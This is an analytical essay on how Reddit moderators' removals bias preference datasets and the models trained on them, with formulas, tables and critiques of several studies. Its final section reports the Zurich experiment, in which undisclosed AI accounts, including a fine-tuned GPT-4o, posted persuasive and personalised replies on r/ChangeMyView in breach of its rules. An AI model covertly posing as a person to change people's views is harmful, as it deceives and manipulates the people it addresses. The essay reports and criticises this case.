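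Others stay and adapt. An article from the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business describes a study of about 10,000 Reddit users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 subreddits. After a removal, users tended to break fewer rules and write posts that earned more upvotes, especially if they had received an explanation or guidelines. They also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed. The extra upvotes suggest that following the rules helped users write what members like, at least in those subreddits, though members may also upvote posts for following the rules. In either case, the users who adapted need not have come to agree with the rules.

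## How removals shape the data a model learns from

A developer who wants to teach a model a subreddit's tastes usually starts with comments that moderators have already filtered. Three public datasets that researchers use for this purpose contain votes on the surviving comments but little or nothing of what moderators removed. The missing comments affect which kinds of answer a model imitates and limit what researchers can learn about taste from the votes.

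### What the datasets leave out

Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) from 18 subreddits where people ask questions, including r/AskHistorians, r/askscience and r/legaladvice. Each example pairs two direct replies to the same question. Because early comments tend to score higher, the researchers kept a pair only if the later comment had outscored the earlier one, and they labelled the later one as preferred. One line of their documentation reverses the order, but it contradicts their own explanation and must be a mistake.

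SHP would have lacked the text of removed comments even without a filter for them. The researchers scraped old threads, starting from each subreddit's 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time. Moderators take down most violations within 24 hours, according to Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, so Reddit would have hidden the removed text before the scrape. The published list of filters does not include one for removed comments. The filters exclude comments by moderators, by the person who asked the question and by users whose accounts no longer exist, as well as comments that score below 2 (every comment starts at 1).

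Stanford chose the subreddits in SHP partly because they were well moderated. It warns against using the dataset to make models less harmful, because the data lack the toxic comments a model would need to recognise toxicity. Similarly, data from a subreddit that deletes jokes lack the examples a model would need to recognise jokes.

Kumar and colleagues built ComPRed, the dataset behind their community-specific models, in a similar way. It covers 187 subreddits on finance, science, history, politics and gender. The preferred comment is again the later one, but it must have at least twice the score of the other. Each thread supplies at most five pairs. The researchers dropped comments that were "deleted or updated since being originally posted". They do not mention removals separately, so it is unclear whether "deleted" includes them.

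ComPRed's comments come from the Reddit part of Dolma, a large public collection of text for training language models. *Dolma* (2024) describes filters that discard anything authors deleted or moderators removed, comments with a score below 3 or fewer than 500 characters, and everything from 26,123 banned or adult subreddits. Kumar and colleagues do not state which of these filters applied to their copy, but they probably used an earlier, less filtered version. They filtered out adult content themselves, which would have been mostly unnecessary after Dolma's filters. Their trained models also write some one-line answers, which would be odd if every training answer had at least 500 characters.

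In that earlier stage, the text that remains of a removed comment depends on when it was copied. Dolma's Reddit text came from Pushshift, an archive that collects comments in real time and records when it retrieved each one (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset*, 2020). Pushshift may still hold the text of a comment it copied before a moderator removed it. If it copied the comment after removal, the text field contains only "[removed]" (*Bottom-up systems at scale*, 2024). Comments that disappear very soon after posting may be missing from the archive, according to *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021).

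A single copy of a thread is therefore unlikely to contain both the text of removed comments and meaningful votes on them. The text is available only before removal, and a score means little until people have had time to vote. Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) preserved the text for *Multilingual Content Moderation* by saving 1.8 million comments as people posted them and checking afterwards which ones moderators had removed. Comments removed soon after posting still had little time to collect votes.

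Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) deliberately excluded removed comments from *VASTU*, a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict which comments a community will approve of. They also excluded very short comments and comments from deleted or banned accounts. They labelled a comment HIGH if its score was above the 95th percentile for its subreddit and LOW if it was below the 70th. Moderators left the LOW comments up, and many may simply have had few readers. A joke that moderators deleted from r/science is in neither group. The benchmark covers nearly the same months as the 2018 study of removals, so the text of many removed comments does exist elsewhere.

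| | SHP | ComPRed | VASTU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subreddits** | 18 | 187 | 15 |
| **Size** | 385,563 pairs | About 1.37 million training pairs | 75,000 comments |
| **Period** | Before 2023 | Up to spring 2023 | May 2016 to February 2017 |
| **Sign of approval** | Later comment has the higher score | Later comment has at least twice the score | Score above the 95th percentile, against below the 70th |
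| **Removed comments** | No stated rule, but Reddit had hidden the text | Drops "deleted or updated" comments | Dropped |

### Filters that act like removals

Researchers' filters can exclude a type of comment as effectively as a moderator can. ComPRed drops comments that contain web addresses, which would exclude any r/AskHistorians answer that links to its sources. It would also miss many of the sources that the subreddit's rules require contributors to provide on request. Contributors can add these by editing the answer, which ComPRed would then exclude as updated, or by replying underneath it, but ComPRed uses only comments posted directly beneath the question. SHP, by contrast, keeps comments that contain links, including the linked words, and usually removes only the address.

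ComPRed also omits pairs in which one comment has more than five times as many sentences as the other. That excludes most direct comparisons between a one-line joke and an in-depth answer. A model could still infer which one voters prefer by comparing each with medium-length answers, but only if voters' preferences are transitive.

Keeping only the pairs in which the later comment won can favour comments that take a long time to write. Suppose members like jokes and sourced answers equally, and whichever comes second outscores the first 30% of the time. Jokes are quick to write, so the answer comes second in 90 of 100 pairs. The dataset will then contain 27 pairs in which the answer won and 3 in which the joke won. A reward model trained on those pairs would predict that answers win 90% of the time, a difference in reward of about 2.2, when the true difference is zero. Each label is reasonable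 by itself, since the winner overcame the disadvantage of being posted later. The error comes from leaving out the pairs in which the earlier comment won. In a subreddit such as r/AskHistorians, this would bias a model in the same direction as moderation does.

### What each training method learns from the survivors

Suppose the comments in a subreddit fall into a few types, such as jokes and sourced answers. For type $i$, let $q_i$ be its share of all the comments people post, and let $s_i$ be its survival rate, the share of them that reach the dataset. Let $u_i$ be its taste score, which is a Bradley–Terry reward that depends only on how much members like comments of that type. The type's share of the surviving comments is

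$$p_i = \frac{q_i s_i}{\sum_j q_j s_j}$$

Supervised fine-tuning on the survivors minimises the average loss $-\sum_i p_i \log \pi_i$, where $\pi_i$ is the probability that the model writes an answer of type $i$. The minimum is at $\pi_i = p_i$, so the model learns to write jokes as often as they appear among the survivors. The result depends on $q_i$ and $s_i$ only through their product, so a subreddit where few people joke can produce the same model as one where many people joke but moderators delete most of the jokes.

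Density methods learn from the same product. Gerard and Volkova represent each comment as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts lie close together. For a new question, their method finds the $k$ most similar earlier contexts, normally 150, and looks at the accepted responses to them. It scores a candidate answer $x$ by

$$\log \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} K(x, x_j)$$

where $K$ is large if $x$ is close to the accepted response $x_j$. The denser of two candidates then becomes the preferred answer in a pair for DPO. If "accepted" means only that a comment stayed up, the sum grows with the number of similar survivors, which is to say with $q_i s_i$. When Gerard and Volkova tested the idea on SHP, they put preferred and non-preferred comments alike into the pool, so the density did not use the vote labels.

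Density also depends on how much the comments resemble one another. Thank-you comments are nearly identical, so they would lie close together, whereas sourced answers cover many different topics. The thank-you comments could therefore have a higher density even if there were fewer of them.

Votes can separate taste from survival under favourable conditions. Removals reduce the number of pairs that compare types $i$ and $j$, but they do not change how often each type wins, provided that

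$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid \text{both survive}) = P(i \text{ beats } j)$$

This holds if a comment's survival depends only on its type and not on anything else that affects its votes. With enough pairs, a reward model would then recover the differences in $u$, even in a subreddit that removes nine out of ten jokes.

Strict moderation makes pairs scarce, because both comments in a pair have to stay up. In the r/AskHistorians thread that Gilbert studied, 39 of 723 comments remained. If all 723 had been direct answers, removals would have cut the number of possible pairs from 261,003 to 741. r/AskHistorians supplies less than 1% of the pairs in SHP and about 0.4% of the training pairs in ComPRed. Moderation may be one reason these shares are small, although many questions there may never have had two good answers to compare.

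When removals eliminate every comment of a type, votes provide no information about that type. No pair contains it, so its taste score does not appear in the loss, and every value fits the data equally well. A real reward model would still score a joke of a kind it had never seen, based on the surviving comments that looked most like it.

DPO combines the two sources. If the reference model has learned the survivors' shares and the votes have revealed $u$, the best model under DPO's objective, or ideal model, is

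$$\pi^*_i \propto q_i\, s_i\, e^{u_i/\beta}$$

The odds of one type against another show what each part contributes:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*_i}{\pi^*_j} = \log\frac{q_i}{q_j} + \log\frac{s_i}{s_j} + \frac{u_i - u_j}{\beta}$$

The first term reflects what people post, the second what moderators allow, and the third what members like. Removing some posts of type $i$ has exactly the same effect on the ideal model as lowering that type's taste score by $\beta \log(1/s_i)$. If moderators delete 90% of jokes, the penalty is 2.3 when $\beta = 1$ but only 0.23 when $\beta = 0.1$. A developer who changes $\beta$ to control how far the model drifts from its reference also changes how much the moderators' decisions count, perhaps unintentionally.

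### A subreddit that removes jokes

In a hypothetical history subreddit, half the comments are jokes, which members like best and moderators usually delete. The rest are sourced answers and comments that only say thank you.

| | Sourced answers | Jokes | Thanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of comments posted, $q$** | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| **Survival rate, $s$** | 95% | 10% | 50% |
| **Taste score, $u$** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
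| **Share of survivors** | 49% | 13% | 38% |
| **Ideal model, $\beta = 1$** | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| **Ideal model, $\beta = 1$, nothing removed** | 12% | 81% | 7% |
| **Ideal model, $\beta = 0.1$** | 0.02% | 99.98% | Almost 0% |

A model fine-tuned on what moderators left up writes jokes 13% of the time. DPO with $\beta = 1$ raises this to 36%, well short of the 81% that the same votes would have produced if moderators had removed nothing. The model's output appears to favor sourced answers, and someone who saw only that output might conclude that members prefer them too.

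With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal model writes almost only jokes. At about $\beta = 0.75$, it writes as many jokes as sourced answers. Below that value, jokes outnumber sourced answers even though the moderators prefer sourced answers.

At low $\beta$, removing nearly all of a type has a very different effect from removing all of it. If only one joke in a thousand survived moderation, the ideal model with $\beta = 0.1$ would still write jokes 98% of the time, but if none survived, it would never write one. A real model would behave less abruptly, since it could hardly learn a reliable taste score from a handful of jokes. The base model would also have read plenty of jokes elsewhere, so fine-tuning would make them rare without ruling them out.

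Kumar and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, but their models probably kept more of the moderators' influence than the bottom row suggests. The formula describes a model that has fully fit its pairs. Kumar and colleagues went through the pairs only once during DPO, with a learning rate 200 times smaller than in fine-tuning, so each trained model likely stayed closer to its reference.

Their choice of pairs has the opposite effect, because requiring the winner to have twice the loser's score excludes close contests. If jokes beat answers in 60% of all pairs but in 80% of the clear ones, the estimated difference in reward rises from 0.4 to 1.4. Only $u/\beta$ appears in the formula, so exaggerating the differences in $u$ has the same effect as lowering $\beta$. Some of the remaining wins may still be narrow, since a score of 2 is twice a score of 1 and one vote could be enough. Baumgartner and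 colleagues also note that Reddit slightly alters the scores it reports to hinder spam bots.

The reference model in Kumar and colleagues' experiments also differs from the one in the table. They fine-tuned it only on preferred answers, so it had already learned something from the votes before DPO began. Rafailov and colleagues recommend this when the model that wrote the answers is unavailable, because it brings the reference model closer to the data.

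In the imaginary subreddit, suppose surviving comments are paired at random and the reference model is trained only on the winners. It would write 54% sourced answers, 19% jokes and 26% thanks. DPO with $\beta = 1$ would then raise jokes to 45%, compared with 36% if DPO started from a reference trained on all survivors. Jokes rise further because members' taste is applied twice, first in selecting the winners and again in DPO, while removals are applied only once. A type of comment that moderators always removed would still be missing, because only surviving comments are paired.

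Moderators in this example remove 61% of all comments, far more than usual. Ye and colleagues found that moderators removed 1.84% of comments across 56 subreddits, with rates in individual subreddits ranging from 0% to 21.74%. If moderators remove a share $R$ of all comments, each type's share of the remaining comments is within $R$ of its share of all posted comments. In a subreddit with the average removal rate, removals would therefore change any type's share by less than two percentage points.

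Such a small change can still matter if it eliminates a rare type of comment that members like. Suppose anecdotes make up 1% of comments and score 1 point higher on taste than all other comments. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal model would write anecdotes 99.6% of the time if moderators left them all up, and never if moderators removed them all. Removing them all would produce an average removal rate of about 1%, which looks harmless.

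Moderators remove a small share of comments, but the ones they remove are not all abusive. When Ye and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about 72% of the removed comments were not offensive. One, from r/halo, expressed disappointment with a Halo-themed console, and other fans of the game may well have enjoyed reading it.

### When survival and taste are not independent

The derivation assumes that moderators are equally likely to remove any joke. Suppose instead that half of the jokes are good, with a taste score of 3, and half are weak, with a score of 1. Moderators leave up 18% of the good jokes and 2% of the weak ones, so 10% of all jokes survive, as before. Nine in ten surviving jokes are good, and their average taste score is 2.8, while the average for all jokes is still 2. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal model writes jokes 58% of the time, compared with 46% if moderators had removed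 good and weak jokes at the same rate.

If a model can tell good jokes from weak ones by reading them, its taste scores for both kinds are still correct. But the votes don't show that members of this subreddit love jokes in general.

A more serious problem arises when survival depends on something that affects votes but isn't in the text. Popular comments have more readers, and so more people who might report them. For example, of two equally good jokes in different threads, one might get 200 upvotes and be removed after three reports. The other might get 3 upvotes, escape moderators' notice, and enter the dataset as a comment that few people liked. If this is common, votes on the surviving comments will underestimate how much members enjoy jokes. The two biases have opposite signs, and it is impossible to tell from the surviving comments which is larger.

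Rules can also change what people post. The derivation treats $q$ as fixed, but someone whose jokes keep disappearing may stop writing them. Earlier evidence that users break fewer rules after a removal fits this, though it does not show how many comments people hold back. Suppose members of the imaginary subreddit respond to the rule by posting a tenth as many jokes, and nothing else changes. They now post 5 jokes instead of 50 for every 20 sourced answers and 30 thank-yous. The ideal model with $\beta = 1$ then writes jokes 5% of the time.

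Recovering the removed comments would not correct this. A researcher who used the moderators' log to restore every deleted joke would find that jokes made up 9% of what people posted, not the original 50%. The rest of the rule's effect is included in $q$, where it looks like a lack of interest in joking. The limit of two percentage points applies only to the removals.

Members who dislike the rules may leave, which changes both $q$ and $u$. Suppose 70% of voters are joke-lovers, who choose a joke over a sourced answer 90% of the time, and the other 30% choose the joke 10% of the time. Jokes win 66% of the votes, a difference in taste score of 0.66. If half of the joke-lovers leave, jokes win only 53% and the difference falls to 0.12, even though nobody's taste has changed. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge this limit on their method, which learns from the people who remain. Former members and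 people who only read contribute nothing to the signal, but a model built from it may still affect them.

Dataset filters can also remove the comments a member wrote before leaving. SHP excludes comments by users whose accounts no longer exist, and VASTU excludes those by deleted or banned users. If a member writes popular jokes for five years and then closes the account in frustration, all five years of comments disappear from the data, including those no moderator objected to. The member's votes on other people's comments remain in the scores.

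Finally, voters may enforce the rules themselves. If they mark down a joke because the subreddit bans jokes, the reward model learns $u_i - c_i$, where $c_i$ is the penalty that voters impose for breaking the rule. The ideal model becomes

$$\pi^*_i \propto q_i\, s_i\, e^{(u_i - c_i)/\beta}$$

and enforcement now enters through both $s$ and $c$. Suppose the penalty for jokes is 1.5, which reduces their apparent taste score from 2 to 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal model writes jokes 11% of the time, compared with 36% when votes reflected only taste.

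Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 made nearly all of the model's output jokes before the penalty was added, but now reduces jokes to 0.2%, because the penalty gives sourced answers the higher apparent score. A developer might choose a low $\beta$ hoping that the model will reflect members' tastes rather than moderators' rules. If members have been voting according to the rules, the model will instead follow the rules even more closely.

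## What trained models have learned about communities

Giving a model the subreddit's name would improve its performance whether it had learned subreddits' rules or their members' tastes. An improvement therefore shows that the model has learned something about particular communities, but not what it has learned. Kumar and colleagues measured this improvement first with reward models that scored real comments and then with language models that wrote new ones.

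### What the subreddit's name adds

The reward models and the language models all started from Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023. One reward model was given only the question and the comments, while another was also given the subreddit's name. Kumar and colleagues then trained language models by DPO with and without the name. They also tested the model trained with names by giving it the name of a random subreddit on the same broad topic. GPT-4 compared the answers and predicted which would get more upvotes in the real subreddit. All figures in the table are percentages.

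| Topic | Reward model's accuracy without the name | Reward model's accuracy with the name | Wins for DPO with the name over DPO without it | Wins for a random name over the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 44.2 |
| Finance | 65.7 | 66.0 | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| Politics | 63.4 | 64.2 | 59.7 | 41.2 |
| History | 64.1 | 65.2 | 62.3 | 43.8 |
| Gender | 63.3 | 64.5 | 55.0 | 46.1 |

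The community's name hardly helped the reward models. In history, the gain was 1.1 points, or about 8 of the 714 test pairs. But the name made a large difference to the classifiers that Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues trained on removals.

Members of similar forums may have similar tastes. The forums could also differ mainly in what their moderators remove, but pairs of surviving comments contain little evidence of that. If r/AskHistorians removes one-line answers and r/History keeps them, few pairs from r/AskHistorians will include a one-line answer. The reward model will therefore have few chances to use the forum's name, even if the two forums' rules are very different.

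The name had a larger effect on written answers. DPO with the name won 55% to 62% of comparisons with DPO without it, while DPO with a random name won only 41% to 48% against DPO with the right one. The model had evidently learned what the names meant, since otherwise a random name would have worked as well as the right one.

A subreddit's name partly indicates its subject. The science group contains 71 subreddits, including r/snakes and r/aviation. A model that treats a question about a sick snake as coming from r/aviation may answer it badly even if it has learned neither forum's norms. Kumar and colleagues also found that the name helped slightly less when a separate classifier could guess the subreddit from the question, as one would expect if the name sometimes just supplied missing context.

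A forum's subject is a less convincing explanation in politics, where many forums discuss the same issues from different sides. When a member of r/Conservative asked for reliable news sources, the model without the forum's name recommended CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. The model with the name suggested *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News. It could have learned this from members' votes, but also from which comments were there to vote on, if moderators had removed recommendations of liberal outlets or people who would recommend them did not post there.

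Supervised fine-tuning alone gives a hint about the second possibility, because it trains the model to copy what is common among surviving comments. Adding the name at that stage made almost no difference in science, finance or politics, while the model with the name won 52% of comparisons in gender and 55% in history. Nearly half of the history questions came from r/AskHistorians. If strict moderation made the surviving answers there unusually long, the name should help in history, but it would help equally if contributors wrote long answers without any rule. Votes also had some influence, because the fine-tuning examples were the higher-scoring comments in their pairs.

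### Judges who predicted upvotes

The size of a win rate from GPT-4 is hard to interpret because its choices do not fit a single scale of quality. In history, the model that had only been fine-tuned with the name lost to DPO without the name 65.4% of the time and to DPO with the name 64.8% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the two DPO models should therefore be about even against each other, but the one with the name won 62.3% of their direct comparisons. Perhaps GPT-4 paid more attention to a forum's character when two answers were otherwise equally good.

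Kumar and colleagues also recruited people to compare answers for eight subreddits, with about 30 questions from each and three raters per question. Raters preferred DPO with the subreddit's name in 46.5% of the 717 judgements and DPO without it in 37.1%, and the rest were ties. The gap was widest in r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Results for the two history forums were mixed, although GPT-4 had favoured the name most in history. The researchers suggest that the history dataset or the model may have been too small.

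Some of the advantage may come from producing fewer broken answers rather than from anything learned about communities. At least one rater marked 14.2% of the answers from the model with the name as gibberish or repetitive, compared with 18.8% from the model without it.

The raters were chosen to resemble each subreddit's members, but many rarely or never used the subreddit. For r/AskWomen, for example, the researchers recruited women who used Reddit. Only 58% of raters used the subreddit they rated at least occasionally, including 13% who used it daily. The rest prepared by browsing it for 5 to 10 minutes and looking at the scores, so they learned about the community from comments its moderators had left up.

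Raters had to predict which answer would get more upvotes and ignore their own preferences. This is a reasonable way to check a model trained on votes, but it cannot separate the effects of enforced rules from those of members' tastes. A rater who picks the longer answer for r/AskHistorians may believe that members enjoy long answers, that members vote according to the rules, or that moderators would delete the short one. GPT-4 answered the same question, and its choices could have rested on any of these assumptions.

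The instructions also described factual errors as minor. Members may overlook such errors, as the expert on r/AskHistorians complained to Gilbert. Moderators who want accurate answers would not consider them minor, so an improvement on this test may not be an improvement by their standard.

### Predicting votes from an answer's traits

Researchers can avoid judges by testing whether a model predicts the votes on real comments. Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, prefer votes to surveys because people who know they are being studied may give respectable answers. In their example, an annotator recommends a nature documentary when the entertaining choice would be *Love Island*. They regard this as bias, which it is if the aim is to measure taste. But the annotator may sincerely think that documentaries are the better way to spend an evening, in which case the survey has recorded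 a value that would not show up in votes.

PrefPalette predicts votes using 19 traits. Nine concern style, such as humour and verbosity. The other ten, such as tradition and achievement, come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. A large language model rewrote comments at five levels of each trait, and small models learned to recognise the trait from these rewrites. Another model then learned from pairs of real comments how much to weight each trait in each context.

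Across 45 subreddits, PrefPalette picked the higher-scoring comment 84.9% of the time, compared with 57.9% for GPT-4o without special training. It did particularly well in r/AskHistorians, at 91.6%. Verbosity had the most weight there, and Li and colleagues connect that weight with the forum's standard of comprehensive answers.

But length correlated only weakly with preference in r/AskHistorians (0.12). The weight measures how much the model uses information about a trait, not how much members like that trait. The traits also contributed little to the predictions overall, since a version without them averaged 83.7%.

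The low correlation does not show that members care little about length, either. If moderators remove short answers, the survivors vary less in length, which weakens any correlation with votes. Suppose length and approval have a correlation of $\rho$ among all submitted answers, and removals reduce the standard deviation of length to a fraction $k$ of what it was. If the relationship is linear, with equal scatter at every length, and removal depends only on length, the correlation among the survivors is

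$$r = \frac{\rho k}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 + \rho^2 k^2}}$$

With $\rho = 0.4$ and $k = 0.3$, this gives 0.13. A forum with a weak taste for long answers and no removals would give about the same number, so a fairly strong taste could look weak in a strictly moderated forum.

PrefPalette's accuracy also depended heavily on when the comments were written. Li and colleagues trained it on comments from 2022, and when they tested it on comments from January 2023, its average accuracy fell to 69.3%, losing almost half of its advantage over guessing. The accuracy of a plain reward model that used only the text fell from 80.9% to 56.2%. Forums seldom change their rules or tastes so much in a month, so the models had probably learned some other patterns too, such as reactions to the events and running jokes of 2022. The January scores may also have been less settled if they were recorded soon after the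 comments were posted.

Li and colleagues caution that upvotes may show what is popular in a community rather than what is desirable. PrefPalette's ten "values" are therefore traits that help predict votes, and members might not endorse them on reflection.

### Comments that are allowed and comments that members value

In the VASTU benchmark, Goyal and colleagues asked whether models could tell highly upvoted comments from ordinary ones, using only comments that moderators had left up. They report a measure called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a model gives a random high-scoring comment a higher rating than a random low-scoring one, with ties counting as half:

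$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_H > s_L) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_H = s_L)$$

Here $s_H$ and $s_L$ are the model's ratings of the two comments. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, trained separately on each subreddit | 0.74 |
| ModernBERT, trained on all 15 subreddits together | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned, with the subreddit's description and the comment above | 0.71 |
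| GPT-4o, prompted with the same context | 0.62 |
| DialogRPT, an older model trained on scores from across Reddit | 0.59 |
| A toxicity detector, with its ratings reversed | 0.45 |

ModernBERT is an encoder, a network that represents text as numbers for tasks such as classification and does not write text. A model that used only whether moderators had left a comment up would rate every comment in the benchmark equally and score 0.5. ModernBERT had therefore learned something more, which could be what members like or how they apply the rules when they vote.

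The second possibility is plausible for personal stories. Goyal and colleagues examined which features influenced a simpler model trained on the same comments. Words such as "I" raised predicted approval in the advice forums and lowered it in the science forums. Two of the three science forums, r/science and r/askscience, ban anecdotes. Since all these comments had stayed up, the lower scores came from voters, who may have found the anecdotes dull or marked them down for breaking the rule. r/legaladvice also bans anecdotes, but the researchers averaged its results with those of the other advice forums, r/personalfinance and r/DIY.

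The toxicity detector's score of 0.45 shows that members were no more likely to highly upvote inoffensive comments than offensive ones. Using toxicity to predict upvotes would have scored 0.55, slightly better than guessing. Moderators had already removed some of the worst comments, so this result applies only to the toxicity they had tolerated or missed.

ModernBERT gained only 0.01 from separate training on each subreddit. Separate training helped more with predicting removals in the study by Kim and colleagues. Together with the results on subreddit names, this might suggest that communities differ more in what their moderators remove than in which surviving comments their members prefer. However, separate models also clearly beat a shared one in *The Language of Approval*, which predicted votes on posts. The studies also use different measures, so this is weak evidence at best.

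Goyal and colleagues report that language models with simple prompts rejected over 80% of the comments that communities valued. In the 150 GPT-4o mistakes they read, the model tended to penalise short comments, inside jokes and swearing that members had rewarded. In expert forums such as r/AskHistorians, it sometimes approved answers that only sounded authoritative. The researchers conclude that such models act more like "moderators" than "curators", perhaps because safety training has led them to treat sanitised text as desirable.

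The wording of the task may explain much of the rejection rate. Under the basic prompt, the model had to judge whether a comment was in the top 5% for its subreddit, but half of the test comments were. A model that used 5% as the base rate and had no other information would answer yes 5% of the time and so miss 95% of the valued comments, even if it had no bias against jokes or swearing.

The models' yes-or-no answers also lowered their AUROC, because every comment a model accepted got the same score. GPT-4o's published averages with full context imply that it accepted roughly 30% of the valued comments and 6% of the others. About five in six of the comments it accepted were therefore valued ones, but it accepted few comments overall. The averages for comments without context imply that GPT-4o missed about 71% of the valued ones and GPT-5-mini about 88%.

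Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *SLM-Mod*, found that prompted models were not good at predicting which comments a community's moderators would remove, as they should be if they resembled those moderators. Small models fine-tuned on the moderation of 15 subreddits had 11.5% higher accuracy and 25.7% higher recall than large models prompted without examples. The large models therefore missed many comments that moderators had removed, as well as many that members had valued. They seem to have applied a general idea of good writing that matched neither group's judgments. Much stronger models were available by late 2026, so these scores do not show the limit of what prompting can do.

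### Resemblance to accepted comments

A developer can also train a model on the comments a community has accepted, without determining whether moderators or members were responsible for accepting them. Density-guided response optimisation (DGRO) does this by preferring answers with a high acceptance density, meaning answers that closely resemble comments accepted in similar contexts.

Gerard and Volkova count comments as accepted on the basis of "moderation, engagement, or sustained participation". The signals they used included upvotes and the depth of replies on Reddit, replies and retweets on Twitter, and likes and reposts on the Russian social network VKontakte. Some of these are doubtful signs of acceptance, since a comment may get many replies because people object to it. Density also doesn't distinguish the effects of moderators from those of members, since moderators who leave thank-you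 comments up and members who upvote them can both add such comments to the accepted pool.

Gerard and Volkova first tested whether density could predict votes in SHP, the Stanford dataset of paired replies. The table compares density with a reward model trained on the vote labels. The last column gives density's advantage over guessing as a share of the reward model's advantage over guessing.

| Subreddit | Test pairs | Accuracy of density | Accuracy of reward model | Share of advantage |
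|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | 164 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 92% |
| r/askhr | 395 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 84% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 1,987 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 68% |
| r/askbaking | 1,544 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 67% |
| r/changemyview | 1,836 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 61% |
| r/asksocialscience | 188 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 47% |
| r/askculinary | 2,563 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 32% |

The r/AskHistorians result is limited evidence for the influence of rules. The subreddit's moderators leave up only a narrow range of answers, and resemblance to those answers (density) predicts votes almost as well as a reward model trained on the votes does. But in r/asksocialscience, which is also an academic question-and-answer forum, density recovered less than half of the reward model's advantage.

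The results from seven subreddits don't settle this question. With 164 test pairs, the standard error for r/AskHistorians is about 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the two methods. The uncertainty for r/asksocialscience is about the same, although the published table gives only 1 point. The forums also differ in subject, answer length and amount of data, and the comparison doesn't measure how strictly moderators enforced the rules. Even if density worked best in the strictest forums, members' tastes could be the reason, because people who dislike the permitted style might have left.

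Density may also detect something simpler than community norms. In r/askhr, a human resources forum, a version that ignored the question and compared each answer with 1,000 random responses still reached 0.68, perhaps just because voters there prefer answers that sound like typical workplace advice. The article's text describes this version as near chance, but its results table shows otherwise for some subreddits.

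Gerard and Volkova argue against such explanations by pointing out that density is more accurate when voters agree more strongly. They say its accuracy should not depend on agreement if density merely favours certain kinds of response. However, if density only favoured long answers, and long answers tended to win by large margins, it would still be more accurate for pairs with large margins while capturing nothing else about the community. The relationship between accuracy and agreement was also not statistically significant in r/AskHistorians, r/changemyview or r/asksocialscience.

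They then applied DGRO to communities without preference labels, including forums where people with eating disorders support one another. Other language models judged the answers on relevance and authenticity (whether an answer had the community's usual tone and manner). In the results table, DGRO won between 53.8% and 57.6% of comparisons with supervised fine-tuning. For the Reddit forum, the table gives 53.8% but the paper's text gives 58.8%.

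Sounding authentic means matching a descriptive norm, which is how members actually write. Members of an eating disorder forum might often write in a way they would not want a newcomer to copy, and a model could imitate it perfectly. Gerard and Volkova warn that acceptance is not endorsement and acknowledge that DGRO can reproduce harmful norms and the preferences of a community's most powerful members. They consider DGRO a tool for analysis that is not ready for deployment without consent and oversight. The accuracy figures are also limited evidence of values, because a method can predict votes well without capturing the views of anyone who did not vote.

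### Recognising a community without knowing what it prefers

A model can learn how a community talks without learning which comments its members will choose. Lin and Wei (2026) tested these abilities separately in *CommunityBench*, using 12,149 questions from 6,919 communities. They gave each model a profile of the community, which another language model had written from the community's most upvoted posts and from comments in the thread.

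DeepSeek-V3 was the best model at picking the option that the community preferred, and it was right 40% of the time. GPT-4o was right 39% of the time. Guessing would give roughly 25%, since each question had about four options. But GPT-4o identified the right community from a list of candidates 84% of the time when it saw a set of responses and how the community's votes were divided among them. It retained 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei hid the votes, so it was mostly recognising communities from their text.

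The first task may be harder partly because votes are noisy. An early comment can outscore a later one because of its position in the thread, which a profile of the community would not show. Even so, GPT-4o's success in the second task is little evidence that it could identify members' tastes, since it could do the task largely without the votes.

In a third task, models wrote answers in a community's style, and the judges, again language models, scored only tone, style and communication habits. DeepSeek-R1 had by far the highest rating, but it picked the preferred option only 32% of the time. This low score may be due to the researchers' limit of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) per response, since DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before answering. Still, a model could score highly on style without predicting preferences well.

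None of these tasks used removals, so a model could do well on all of them without knowing what moderators forbid. Lin and Wei suggest adding moderation logs and explicit rule-following in future work.

### A community-aligned model that broke the community's rules

In 2025, a model its creators called "Community Aligned" turned out to have been breaking the rules of r/ChangeMyView. Researchers at the University of Zurich had posted comments there from AI accounts from November 2024 to March 2025, without telling members. According to their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, they randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post, and personalised replies also used the author's inferred age, gender, politics and other attributes. Community-aligned replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on past comments that had earned a delta for changing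 someone's view.

The researchers wanted the fine-tuned model to match the community's writing style and "implicit norms", but they trained it on comments that had persuaded somebody. The selection did not use votes or removals, so the model had no direct evidence of what most members liked or what moderators prohibited.

Community-aligned replies earned deltas 9% of the time, compared with 17% for generic replies, 18% for personalised ones and 3% for people's comments. Imitating past winners may have made the model less persuasive than the generic approach. But the generic replies came from a combination of three language models, so the fine-tuning may not explain the difference.

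r/ChangeMyView does not allow undisclosed AI-generated content or bots, as Ho (2025) reported when the experiment became public. The researchers admitted breaking the community's rules in a note to the moderators, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They apologised but argued that the importance of the research justified it.

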